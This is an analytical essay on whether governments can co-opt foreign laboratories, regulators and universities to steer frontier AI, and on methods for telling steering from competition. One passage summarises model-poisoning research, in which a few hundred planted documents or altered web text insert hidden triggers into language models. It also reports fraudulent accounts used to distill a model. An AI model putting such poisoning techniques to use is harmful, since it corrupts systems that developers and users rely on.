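# Whether one state can co-opt another's institutions to steer frontier AI development

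## What the claim says and the arguments on each side

The claim is that a government can use an institution in another country for its own aims and so change a decision about the most advanced artificial intelligence. The institution may be a laboratory, a company, a regulator or a university, or something as loose as a public debate. People in Washington usually make the claim about China, but the American, British, European and Gulf governments also have reasons to try this and some means of doing so.

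Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do that work: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu in China, with a few others close behind. Governments regulate these companies, buy from them, subsidise some of them and have disputes with them, but generally do not run them.

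The claim has four parts, and a convincing example has to supply all of them:

1. An outside government, meaning the one that tries to influence an institution in another country. The government of that other country is the home government.
2. A foreign institution, which keeps its own name, staff and legal form throughout.
3. A channel. Money, people, supply, law, testing and persuasion are the main ones.
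4. A decision about frontier AI that comes out differently: what to train and on which chips, what to release and to whom, what to publish, which rules to write.

Most of the difficulty lies in the fourth part. An outside government can spend, recruit and lobby for years and change nothing. Steering an institution means changing a decision in the direction the government wanted. Any claim that this happened depends on what the institution would have done if left alone, which nobody can observe directly.

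### What frontier AI needs and who controls it

The first resource is compute, the chips and processing time that a company uses to train and run its models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that most developers want, and most Chinese models run on them too, according to *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an Asia Society essay by Graylin, a businessman who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. The American government influences who gets these chips through export controls, which are laws that require a government licence before goods, software or know-how go to foreigners. After it allowed sales of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, to China, the Chinese government made its own companies seek approval before buying. Graylin cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, which suggest that Nvidia had so far sold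 none. Chinese developers are short of compute. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, reports an estimate that all Chinese owners combined hold about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google.

Researchers are the second input. Universities train them, visa offices admit or refuse them, and companies compete to hire them. Mahmood cites an estimate that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American companies earned their first degrees in China. Governments can also keep researchers from leaving, as China has done by restricting foreign travel for some of its AI researchers.

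Frontier AI developers also need capital. Mahmood quotes an estimate that a single large training run could cost as much as $400 million in 2024, and the largest runs cost more now. Investors, cloud companies and state funds supply the money, subject to any screening of foreign investment by the home government. The sums differ greatly between the United States and China. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, whereas Zhipu raised around $2 billion from all its funding rounds and its stock market listing, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

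Electricity supply depends on utilities, grid operators and local planning authorities. China has the advantage here. Graylin says that the country adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, and the state pays up to half the power bill of some large data centres.

The last input is permission to release a model. China requires security assessments and tests how models handle politically sensitive subjects, as Wang and Gewirtz describe in a summer 2026 opinion article. The United States has no comparable general licensing requirement, but in June 2026 its government used an export control order to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the company then switched it off for everyone.

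An outside government can influence some of these inputs more easily than others. The home government almost entirely controls permission to release, and local bodies mostly control electricity, so an outsider would have to work through a regulator or public opinion. Money and people cross borders, and an outside government can supply both. Advanced chips may form a chokepoint, meaning a supply or service that others need and that one state, or a few firms it can command, can withhold.

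### What co-optation means

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave "co-optation" its technical sense in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress set up this federal agency in 1933 to build dams, sell power and improve farming in a poor part of the American South. The TVA had powerful opponents and needed local support, so it ran its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges and their advisory services, which had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a lobby for the better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, which he defined as an organisation taking new people or groups into its leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence.

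The TVA got its local support, but it changed along with the bodies it absorbed. Its agricultural staff took on the outlook of the colleges. They did little for tenant farmers and for the Black colleges, sided against other federal farm agencies working in the valley, and pushed the TVA away from its early policy of keeping the land around its reservoirs publicly owned.

Selznick distinguished formal co-optation, in which outsiders get seats and titles but little power, from informal co-optation, in which an organisation quietly gives a real say to people strong enough to demand it. A similar distinction appears in Loterre's *cooptation* entry, which takes its wording from the *Encyclopedia of Governance* and says the process may be merely symbolic or may lead to "goal displacement", where an organisation's resources go to purposes other than the original ones. *Power Plays*, a later historical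 reanalysis, disputes Selznick's picture of the TVA. It puts conflict and "ruthless domination" at the centre of the agency's early years, and on that reading what looks like absorption may just be the result of one side winning a fight.

In arguments about AI, the word usually has the reverse meaning. A government co-opts a laboratory when it brings the laboratory to serve the government's aims while the laboratory keeps its name, staff and legal form. The word has that sense from here on, but Selznick's sense is still relevant. A company that gives a foreign state fund a board seat to secure its finances is in the position of the TVA, because it has absorbed an outsider and its own aims may shift as a result. The seat alone shows little, since the co-optation may be of the formal kind. The company can also influence the government, which may end up defending the company's interests because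 its own plans depend on the company.

A hypothetical example helps distinguish co-optation from similar concepts. Suppose a laboratory plans to publish a new model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) in the spring, and a foreign government would prefer that it didn't.

- If the government's spies copy the model and the laboratory publishes on schedule, that is extraction. Knowledge, people or technology have left the institution, and its decisions are what they were.
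- If the government threatens to stop the laboratory's chip supply, and the laboratory holds the model back, that is coercion. The laboratory would publish the day the threat lifted.
- If officials argue in the open that publication is dangerous, and the laboratory could ignore them at no cost but agrees, that is persuasion.
- If the home government has made a joint policy with the outside government and passes the instruction on, that is alliance.
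- If, after some years of the outside government's money or advice, the laboratory's own staff hold such models back as a matter of house policy, that is co-optation.

These categories overlap in practice. Compliance that is coerced for long enough becomes habit, and persuasion by officials who also award contracts always carries some pressure. The distinctions still matter because coercion and persuasion can steer a decision without any co-optation, while symbolic co-optation can leave decisions unchanged. The claim therefore has a weaker form, that outside governments can steer frontier AI development, and a stronger one, that they can do so by co-opting the institution. Much of the evidence cited for the stronger form supports only the weaker one, or concerns extraction and supports neither.

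### The arguments for

The most fully developed argument was originally about finance and the internet, not AI. *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), begins with how economic networks grow. A new bank or server usually does best by linking to one that already has many links, so early leaders pull further ahead and most traffic ends up passing through a few hubs, even if nobody intends this. SWIFT, which carries payment instructions between banks, began in 1973 because European banks and some American ones feared having to rely on a system that belonged to a single New York rival. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

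A state with power over such a hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one watcher can observe everyone else. It can also shut others out of the hub or penalise them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the general idea as an actor exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over the others in it.

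Besides its position, the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that jurisdiction. Farrell and Newman's argument relies heavily on the second condition. In bank messaging, the United States and its allies can both watch other states and exclude them, as long as the allies agree among themselves. On the internet, the United States can watch without asking its allies, because so much of the infrastructure falls under American law, but it lacks the domestic institutions to order another state cut off. The United States has the same large market in both cases, so market size cannot explain the difference.

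Farrell and Newman mention supply chains only in passing and exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers, but their argument seems to fit the advanced chips used for frontier AI, which have few suppliers. Transformer describes American policy under President Biden as an attempt to slow China "using chips as a chokepoint". Frontier AI may also provide a panopticon. Graylin points out that a company that keeps its model on its own servers can track who uses it and how, while the maker of a model that anyone can download cannot. A government would still need a law or a willing company to use those records.

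SWIFT also comes close to co-optation proper. It remained a cooperative with its headquarters near Brussels, and kept the same name and members, while the United States and its allies obliged it to supply information and cut off designated parties. The American sanctions on Iran that returned in 2018 went further, because many of the penalties fell on foreign firms that may have had no presence in the United States. However, Washington needed European agreement over SWIFT, so the case is partly one of alliance. The clearest examples also involve stopping an activity rather than directing it. Farrell and Newman do list "compel policy change" among the uses of a hub, but it is probably much easier to deny a foreign laboratory its chips than to use the chips to choose its research programme.

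A second argument is that China acquires foreign technology through a state system with its own offices, laws and staff. William Hannas, a former CIA officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has argued this for years with his colleague Huey-Meei Chang. In *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation*, his testimony to a committee of the US Congress, Hannas (2023) sorted the channels into legal ones such as joint laboratories, illegal ones such as theft, and "extralegal" ones, whose legality nobody can determine because nobody examines them. He put particular weight on American cooperation, saying that academics and companies had been eager to help.

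Hannas counted more than a hundred people he calls "co-optees" of the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese recruitment scheme, who were supporting Chinese AI programmes. These were individual researchers, and their recruitment doesn't show that their universities decided anything differently. Nearly everything in the testimony is extraction as defined above. It comes closest to describing steering when it cites a 2020 notice in which China's education ministry told universities to found international academic bodies, promote international standards and ethical norms for AI, and train people to take part in its global governance. The notice describes an ambition to shape other people's decisions, but it is a plan, and other governments have similar ones. David Sacks, while he was the White House's lead official on AI, said victory would mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack".

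Mahmood makes the boldest version of the argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former officials of the first Trump administration. He describes a single Chinese campaign to steal from American AI and to subvert it. The evidence of theft is substantial. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets from Google. Anthropic has reported that Chinese developers used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models and train their own models on the answers. This practice, called distillation, is a form of extraction, as was the theft from Google.

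Only the part about subversion bears on the claim, and there Mahmood turns to prediction, writing that China "may soon" sabotage American development. His main worry is model poisoning, in which somebody plants text in a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves on cue. He has reason to think this is feasible. One experiment found that about 250 malicious documents could poison a model with 13 billion parameters, and that the number needed did not grow with the size of the model. In another case, a single Western researcher planted a hidden trigger in R1, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, by altering text on the open internet. But Mahmood gives no instance of Chinese operatives doing the same to an American laboratory. Poisoning is also an odd fit for the claim, because it would change what a model does without anyone at the laboratory making a decision.

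His argument about insiders needs the same care. He infers from the 38% figure that those researchers are likely Chinese nationals, and from a Chinese law requiring citizens to assist state intelligence that they have little choice but to comply. The law does create a means of pressure, but it doesn't show how many people have been pressured, how many complied, or whether any of them had a say in what their employer chose to build.

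American analysts have begun to recommend something similar for their own side. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal artificial general intelligence (AGI) technology if China gets it first. It also recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, which it defines as AI that reaches human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Reverse engineering or theft would be extraction, while a successful intervention would steer China's AI development. These recommendations are not evidence that either has happened, and a reader who discounts Mahmood's forecasts should discount them equally.

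### The arguments against, and the replies

Sceptics first argue that the state where a laboratory sits can undo whatever an outsider arranges with it. Wang and Gewirtz give examples from China, where the state has blocked its companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips, kept certain researchers from travelling, and ordered the unwinding of Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents. The US government showed comparable power over an American company with its order on Fable 5. An outside government that wants a lasting change must get it past a home government that has courts, police and usually strong views of its own.

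The extralegal channels Hannas describes weaken this objection, because a government can veto only what it notices. He told Congress that American efforts to monitor foreign science and technology were "pathetic". A home government will probably notice the sale of a company, but it may learn of a professor's second appointment or a laboratory's choice of research topic years later or never. The outsider may also influence the home regulator itself, in which case the final decision rests with the institution under influence. The objection is therefore strong for large, public transactions and much weaker for small, quiet ones, though the small ones are also less likely to determine anything important about frontier AI.

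Graylin's main objection is that firms follow profit. He argues that Chinese AI consists of many companies competing to survive, not the arm of the state that Washington imagines. Zhipu earns over 60% of its revenue from systems installed on business customers' premises, and MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad. Several of these firms give their models away, each for its own commercial reason. Alibaba wanted cloud customers, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its products. Graylin adds that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before January 2025. If firms make decisions for reasons like these, much of what looks like foreign direction is ordinary competition, in which each state advances its own AI through its own institutions and affects other states only through rivalry, trade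 or example.

Farrell and Newman would hardly dispute the commercial motives. They argue that businesses build hubs for business reasons and that states then find a use for them. On this view, an outside government gains influence through a firm's pursuit of profit. A company with 70% of its revenue abroad has a great deal to lose if foreign governments close their markets to it. Graylin concedes that the Chinese state can direct its firms when it sees a critical national interest at stake, and mentions its recent push for leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. That concession is about a home government, so it offers little support for the claim, but it shows that commercial motives and state direction can coexist in one company. The profit objection establishes only that a firm's compliance is weak evidence of influence when its interests coincide with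 an outside government's wishes.

Another difficulty is that a state that withholds something gives everyone else a reason to develop a substitute. Farrell and Newman's own history has examples. Britain had a near monopoly of submarine telegraph cables before the First World War, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. SWIFT began as a way to escape dependence on one bank. Graylin thinks the same is happening with chips. He says the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while American controls were tightening, and that denying China chips has sped up the growth of its own chip industry, which leaves Washington with less to bargain with later.

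The size of the gap is less certain than he suggests. Mahmood, using a different measure, puts the American lead at about seven months. A narrowing gap also doesn't show that the controls failed, because distillation, published research and good engineering would narrow it too, and nobody knows how small it would be without the controls. Graylin acknowledges that the controls have had a near-term effect and that Chinese alternatives remain one or two generations behind. This roughly fits Farrell and Newman's view that networks resist change over the short to medium term but may shift in the longer run. Whether the delay matters depends on how much is decided in the meantime and on what the outside government wanted. If a laboratory abandons American chips for Chinese ones because of American policy, that policy has influenced a decision about frontier AI but has not steered it, because Washington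 did not want the switch.

Governments have trouble controlling their own laboratories, which may be the hardest fact to reconcile with the claim that foreign states can control them. Wang and Gewirtz describe an increasingly sharp contest between governments and ambitious companies. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company objected to the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the dispute over Fable 5 followed within months. The Chinese state got its way with Alibaba and its peers after 2020, but its actions led Alibaba's shares to lose around two-thirds of their value and venture funding to collapse. If a government with full legal authority over companies has to fight this hard or do this much economic damage to control them, a foreign government without that authority should expect to do worse.

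This argument is stronger for the United States than for China, where, as Wang and Gewirtz say, nobody doubts that the state wins in the end. It also assumes that a government must control a company to influence it. An outside government may want to change only one decision, and may offer something that the home government does not. A company on bad terms with its own government might be more open to approaches from another. This is conjecture, but the quarrels that Wang and Gewirtz describe make it less far-fetched than it would have been a few years ago.

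Finally, talk of a foreign threat can benefit the companies that raise it. Transformer traces how American companies have used the threat from China. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors in 2018, when they were questioning him about a privacy scandal. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which said that a Californian AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of every item it asked for. In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up, but one official later decided that this was a sales pitch.

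Transformer discloses connections of its own. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has close links with Anthropic and has also funded CSET, where Hannas works. The same foundation has therefore funded the organisations behind both a leading account of the Chinese threat and a leading criticism of such accounts. Graylin's long career in business between the two countries might incline him towards open trade. These interests don't show that anyone is wrong, and American companies also lobby for opposing policies. Anthropic has asked for tighter export controls and Nvidia has called them misguided, both citing China as the reason.

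Transformer's article also disputes a slightly different claim, that China is racing towards AGI. It notes that the government's main AI strategy does not mention the term and that Beijing has made no move to pool the country's compute. Hannas thinks that China is pursuing AGI aggressively, by several routes. CNAS takes a position between the two, that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide the Chinese field as it does Silicon Valley. The disagreement matters because a government with little interest in AGI has less reason to steer the foreign laboratories that are trying to build it. Even without racing towards AGI, though, it may still seek their chips or staff, or try to slow American AI development.

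### What each side should expect to find

If outside governments can steer frontier AI, the record should contain cases, with names and dates, in which a company or regulator had a plan, an outside government acted, and the plan changed in the direction that government wanted. Neither profit nor domestic policy should explain the change. If the stronger form of the claim is true, the change should also last after the payments or threats end, and the institution's own staff should defend it as theirs.

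The supporters do not all predict the same culprits. On Farrell and Newman's theory, the power belongs to whoever has jurisdiction over the hubs and the laws to use it, which means the United States above all, then the European Union and increasingly China. The best examples should therefore involve the US government and foreign firms that depend on American technology, and most should be cases of denial. On Hannas and Mahmood's account, the place to look is American universities and laboratories, for signs of Chinese government influence. If they are right about steering as well as theft, the evidence should appear in research agendas, publication choices or release decisions, and not only in what leaked out.

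Sceptics expect states to make many attempts to co-opt foreign institutions but to change few decisions. Where an institution does change course, they would look for a home government that already wanted the change or a firm that stood to gain from it. They expect chokepoints to weaken as substitutes become available, and the strongest interventions to come from governments acting on their own companies. They also expect the loudest accusations of co-option to come from people with something to sell. Some outcomes fit both sides' accounts equally well, such as a firm giving way to a foreign government when that was also the profitable choice.

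## How to tell steering from ordinary competition

A government can publicly call for a decision and get it without having had any influence on it. In *The Concept of Power*, a 1957 political science paper, Dahl argues that one party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do something it would not otherwise have done. He gives the example of a man on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers when he sends traffic left at a junction, most of which would have gone straight on.

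Steering differs from ordinary competition in much the same way. Five questions help to separate them, and they apply equally to every government:

1. Direction: did the outside government direct, pay or threaten the institution?
2. Access: did it reach someone who makes the decision?
3. Change: would the decision have gone otherwise without it?
4. Reach: did the change touch frontier compute, training, release or safety rules?
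5. Persistence: did the change last once the target had adapted?

Dahl set three conditions for any power relation. The powerful party must act before the other responds, the two must be connected, and the act must change the probability of the response. These correspond roughly to direction, access and change. Reach is also needed because the claim is about frontier AI, and persistence is needed because companies and governments find ways around obstacles.

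Direction means an act aimed at the institution, before it decided, to bring about a particular result. A specific request counts even if the institution could refuse it without consequences, because persuasion can steer. A minister's speech to a general audience about the dangers of publishing models does not count. Ordinary competition usually involves no direction. If a Chinese company releases a cheap model and an American company brings forward its own launch in reply, the release has changed an American decision without anyone in Beijing needing to ask for it.

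The order of events can mislead an investigator about who influenced whom. Dahl imagines a company president whose senior staff comply with every policy he announces. An investigator then finds that the head of sales had proposed each policy to him first. Similarly, a foreign ministry that recommends a testing rule to a regulator may have taken the rule from the regulator's own draft.

Access is the easiest of the five to check. Dahl notes that an inquiry can stop early if the two parties have no connection. A laboratory's press office does not decide what it trains, and a junior researcher seldom does. Steering through public debate requires two links, because a social media campaign has to change public opinion and that opinion has to affect whoever votes on the law or issues the permit.

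The reach criterion excludes influence over an institution that doesn't affect frontier AI development. For example, a foreign embassy that gets a university to cancel a speaker has steered the university but not frontier AI development.

Persistence is whether a change lasts once those affected have adapted. A laboratory that loses its chip supply may rent computing time abroad, and a developer that loses a site may build in the next county. Because adaptation takes time, early accounts of a disruption tend to overstate it. A short-lived change is still steering, but it matters less and is weaker evidence of co-optation.

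A case counts as steering only if direction, access, change and reach are all present. If a state directed an effort that changed nothing, the attempt failed. Changes that no state directed are the result of competition, imitation or accident. Often nobody knows whether one of the four criteria is met, and the case remains undecided.

### Measuring the effect

The effect of an outside government's action is the difference between the outcome with that action and the outcome without it. For a yes-or-no decision, Dahl expresses this as a difference between two probabilities. He supposes that a student, Jones, has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.99 minus 0.01, or 0.98. If a polite request leaves the chance at one in a hundred, Dahl's power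 through that request is zero.

The measure can also be negative. In Dahl's example, whenever a father asks his son to mow the lawn, the boy goes swimming, though he would otherwise have stayed at home. An effect opposite to the one intended is influence but not steering, as when American chip controls push a Chinese laboratory towards Chinese chips.

Only one outcome ever happens, either with foreign interference or without it, so analysts have to estimate the other. Fearon (1991) argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that researchers who cannot run experiments have only two ways to do this. They can imagine the same case without the suspected cause, or they can look for real cases that resemble it but lack that cause.

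If a laboratory has held back a model, its earlier release plans, its budget and conversations among its staff might help show what it would have done without foreign influence, though nobody can be sure. The laboratory could also be compared with similar ones that no foreign government approached, but those may differ in other ways that affect the decision. Governments probably approach institutions that already lean their way, and those institutions would have been more likely to make the desired decision anyway. A simple comparison would then overstate the influence.

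Fearon advises making the imagined case explicit and defensible. For example, the claim that the laboratory would have published the weights in April can be compared with its calendar, whereas the claim that it "would have been more open" is too vague to check.

Estimates of a delay should also separate the part a foreign government caused from the rest. In a hypothetical case, a one-gigawatt data centre opens a year late, and a foreign government's action accounts for 5% of the delay, or about 18 days.

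- Capacity lost to the foreign action: 1 GW × 1 year × 5% = 0.05 GW-years.
- Share of a year's output from a national fleet of 10 GW: 0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.5%.
- Share lost if developers replace 80% of the missing capacity elsewhere: 0.5% × 20% = 0.1%.

The last figure is equivalent to switching off the whole fleet for about nine hours. A headline about a foreign campaign and a gigawatt of delayed computing power would be accurate but would give a poor idea of the effect.

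The result depends heavily on the 5%, which is also the hardest number to know. Suppose instead that the council refused the permit by a single vote and foreign money had bought that vote. The foreign action would then account for the whole year's delay, and the loss would be 10% of the fleet's annual output before replacement and 2% after it. The example shows that an estimate of the harm needs figures for both the foreign share and replacement, not that foreign campaigns are harmless.

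Under this definition, a foreign-backed group that opposed the site had no effect, however much it spent, if a domestic group would have stopped the site for just as long on its own. The foreign-backed group may still have broken the law, but whether it is to blame is a separate question from whether it changed the outcome.

### Innocent explanations

Researchers faced this problem when explaining why so many countries adopted similar policies at around the same time. The share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30% in 1980 to almost 60% in 2000, while governments in many regions sold state companies and opened their markets to foreign capital. Some observers attributed these changes to American pressure. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) treat coercion as one of four ways one country's choices can affect another's, alongside competition, learning and emulation. Each of the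 four has to explain the evidence better than the null hypothesis that each government decided independently in response to its own circumstances.

In AI, four innocent explanations are common enough to check every time. One is that the institution wanted the same thing as the outside government. Simmons and colleagues mention research finding that governments often accept loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want outsiders to impose the conditions. A regulator that has long wanted stricter testing of models might welcome a foreign demand for it in the same way, and its earlier drafts and speeches would show the preference. Even then, the foreign demand may have had an effect by giving the regulator an argument it needed to win over its own ministers.

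A foreign government's lobbying and a regulator's action may have a common cause. After a serious accident with a model, for example, the government might lobby for new rules in the same month that the regulator starts writing them. We can test this by looking at countries where nobody lobbied. If regulators there also acted, the lobbying probably added little.

The outside government may have backed the side that was already winning. Dahl ran into this problem when he and two colleagues used recorded votes to rank 34 American senators by influence. A senator who always guessed how the majority would vote, and voted with it, would have ranked first without having any influence. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. A government that funds a protest movement after the movement has started to win looks powerful for the same reason, and officials who have to report successes to their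 superiors may even prefer such movements. The useful evidence is how large the campaign was, and how well it was doing, before the money arrived.

The last of the four is imitation. Regulators copy foreign laws and laboratories copy each other's safety policies, sometimes because the original worked and sometimes because its source is prestigious. The foreign example changes the decision, but no government has directed it. Copying becomes direction if the outside government pays for it or makes something the institution needs conditional on it.

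These explanations can each be partly true. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, suggest dividing a mixed explanation into separate hypotheses, ranging from mostly one cause, through roughly equal shares, to mostly the other. Evidence can then favour "mostly local anger, with some foreign help" over "mostly foreign organisation, with some local anger", or the reverse. The claim "foreign influence played a role" covers both and is almost impossible to refute.

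### Weighing evidence within a case

Process tracing is the close examination of evidence from a single case to work out what caused what. Mahoney explains that it can help establish that a first event took place, that a later outcome took place, and that the first caused the second. People who allege foreign influence often establish the event and the outcome but assume the causal link.

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, distinguishes four tests of evidence by whether passing is necessary for accepting a hypothesis, sufficient for it, both or neither. In the invented examples below, the laboratory described earlier, which planned to publish a model's weights in the spring against a foreign government's wishes, has now held the model back.

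| Test | Evidence | If the case passes | If the case fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The laboratory's director spoke at a conference that the foreign government hosted three months earlier. | Steering is slightly more likely. | Steering is slightly less likely. |
| Hoop | The foreign government's offer reached the laboratory before its board decided. | Steering remains possible. | The offer cannot have caused the decision. |
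| Smoking gun | The director's email tells staff to hold the model back because the foreign grant depends on it. | The evidence strongly supports steering. | Steering is somewhat less likely, since such emails are rare. |
| Doubly decisive | Complete and candid minutes show a vote to publish, then the offer, then a reversal because of the offer. | The evidence confirms steering and eliminates the rival explanations. | The minutes give another reason, and steering is out. |

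The same evidence can belong to different tests, depending on what the investigator assumes. The hoop test in the table assumes that the offer was the only possible channel. If the laboratory had guessed what the foreign government wanted and complied before anyone wrote to it, the date of the offer would prove much less. This is why Collier warns against treating the categories rigidly.

Doubly decisive evidence is rare, but several weaker pieces of evidence can sometimes be as conclusive together. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse's trainer dies from a blow to the head. Hoop tests rule out a human suspect and suicide. Several weaker clues then point to the horse, which had kicked the trainer when he tried to injure it. This method works only if the list of possible explanations is complete. An investigator who has excluded profit,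 safety worries and pressure from the home government might conclude that foreigners made the laboratory hold its model back, when in fact the company did so because it was embarrassed by the model's poor performance.

Fairfield and Charman would drop the named tests, because evidence supports a hypothesis to a greater or lesser degree and never falls neatly into types. They prefer Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In the odds form, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation, gives it:

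posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely one hypothesis is relative to another before considering the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. Evidence that is equally likely under both hypotheses has a ratio of one and leaves the odds unchanged, even if it looks suspicious.

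In another invented example, a group is campaigning for a bill to restrict large AI models, and an investigator wants to know whether a foreign government is steering the group. "Steered" here means that the government changed what the group decided to do, whether or not the group then changed the law. The prior odds of steering are 1 to 9, so out of 1,000 such campaigns, 100 are steered and 900 are not.

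The investigator finds that the group sent legislators an advocacy letter before the bill appeared. If this happens in 60% of steered campaigns and 50% of unsteered ones, the likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2, and the odds of steering rise from 1:9 to 1.2:9. Among the 1,000 campaigns, 60 steered and 450 unsteered ones would include such a letter, so the probability of steering rises from 10% to about 12%.

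Suppose instead that the investigator finds a written instruction and a payment from the foreign government. Suppose also that investigators find this evidence in 20% of steered campaigns and 0.5% of unsteered ones, where the document is forged or the group took the money for something it was going to do anyway. The likelihood ratio is 40. Of the 1,000 campaigns, investigators would find such evidence in 20 steered ones and four or five unsteered ones, so the probability of steering rises from 10% to about 82%.

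The letter would probably look worse in a newspaper than it should, given these numbers. Fairfield and Charman recommend measuring evidence in decibels, by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The letter scores 0.8, just below the one decibel that the statistician I. J. Good thought was the smallest difference people could reliably judge. The instruction scores 16, but Fairfield and Charman suggest about 30 for decisive evidence, so even a written order with a payment leaves some doubt.

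Most of that doubt comes from the 0.5%. "Unsteered" covers several different situations, which is why Fairfield and Charman insist on naming each rival hypothesis. A genuine instruction would be almost impossible if the group had no foreign contact, but might be fairly common if the group gladly took money for what it already planned. Raising the 0.5% to 5% cuts the likelihood ratio from 40 to 4 and the final probability from 82% to about 31%, so overlooking an innocent explanation can affect the result more than the document does.

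The result also depends on the prior. Someone who started at 1% would reach only about 29% after seeing the instruction, while someone who started at 50% would reach about 98%. Fairfield and Charman suggest trying several priors, or reporting only the likelihood ratio and letting readers supply their own prior. They admit that the numbers in a case like this are partly arbitrary, but the method helps two people who disagree find out whether they differ over the prior, the evidence or the list of rival explanations. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of the pair's later book, Bennett (2022) finds the approach useful even for researchers who prefer to reason informally, without numbers.

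Evidence from several sources may also overlap. If five newspapers report that a foreign government is behind a campaign and all five rely on the same think tank, the fifth report adds almost nothing to the first. Fairfield and Charman's rule is to ask how likely each new piece of evidence is, given the evidence already counted. The letter and the instruction would together bring the probability to about 84% only if, within each group of campaigns, finding one made the other no more or less likely.

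Accusations need similar care. Fairfield and Charman treat testimony as the fact that a source made a statement, and ask how likely the source was to make it under each hypothesis. A developer that wants to build a data centre has a reason to blame local protests on foreigners whether or not foreigners are involved, so its accusation has a likelihood ratio close to one. An admission by the same developer that the protests were local would be more informative. A government's denial that it meddled abroad is about as uninformative as the developer's accusation.

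### Covert action

An outside government's direction is hard to establish when that government tries to hide it. American intelligence agencies described how Russia does this in their assessment of its interference in the 2016 presidential election, published with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017). They wrote that Russian campaigns use front organisations, agents of influence, false-flag operations and cutouts (go-betweens who conceal where orders come from) so that Moscow can deny involvement.

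The assessment also shows how much can remain unknown after a large investigation. The agencies had high confidence that President Putin had ordered the campaign, which answers the question of direction. They expressly made no assessment of its effect on the result, so the question of change remained open. They also withheld much of their evidence to protect their sources, so outsiders had to judge the agencies' reliability as well as their conclusions. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review 2016 ICA on Election Interference* (2025) identified procedural and tradecraft problems in how the agencies produced the assessment. A reader without access to the classified version can reasonably treat it as strong testimony, which is still weaker evidence than the underlying documents.

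Covert action leaves records. Someone has to pay the go-betweens, and banks record the payments. Online campaigns need accounts, domain names and servers, and the agencies observed that every kind of cyber operation "leaves a trail". Go-betweens can defect, quarrel or face trial. There may also be signs at the target institution, such as a draft containing text that no employee wrote, a meeting missing from the official diary or a sudden reversal that the staff cannot explain. But a foreign official who wins over a professor through years of friendly dinners may leave almost no evidence. Investigators are therefore more likely to find large paid campaigns than quiet personal influence, so the cases that become public are probably not typical.

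Failing to find evidence of steering means more when the search was likely to find it. In the invented campaign, investigators find a written instruction in 20% of steered cases and 0.5% of unsteered ones. Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence against steering, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.8, and it lowers the probability of steering from 10% to about 8%. If the investigators had a court order for the group's bank records and emails, and that search would find the instruction in 90% of steered cases, finding nothing would lower the probability from 10% to about 1%.

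The clue in "Silver Blaze" is of this kind. The dog at the stable did not bark in the night, which suggests that it knew the intruder. Collier counts this as only a "straw in the wind". It would be even weaker evidence if the dog often slept through visitors, and no evidence at all if nobody had been near enough to hear it bark.

If finding a written instruction would be evidence of steering, then searching for one and failing to find it is evidence against steering, even if only slight. Some accusers instead treat the lack of evidence as a sign of how skilled the foreign spies must be. But a search can't test an accusation if either result would count in its favor. The opposite mistake is to declare an institution free of foreign influence when nobody has looked.

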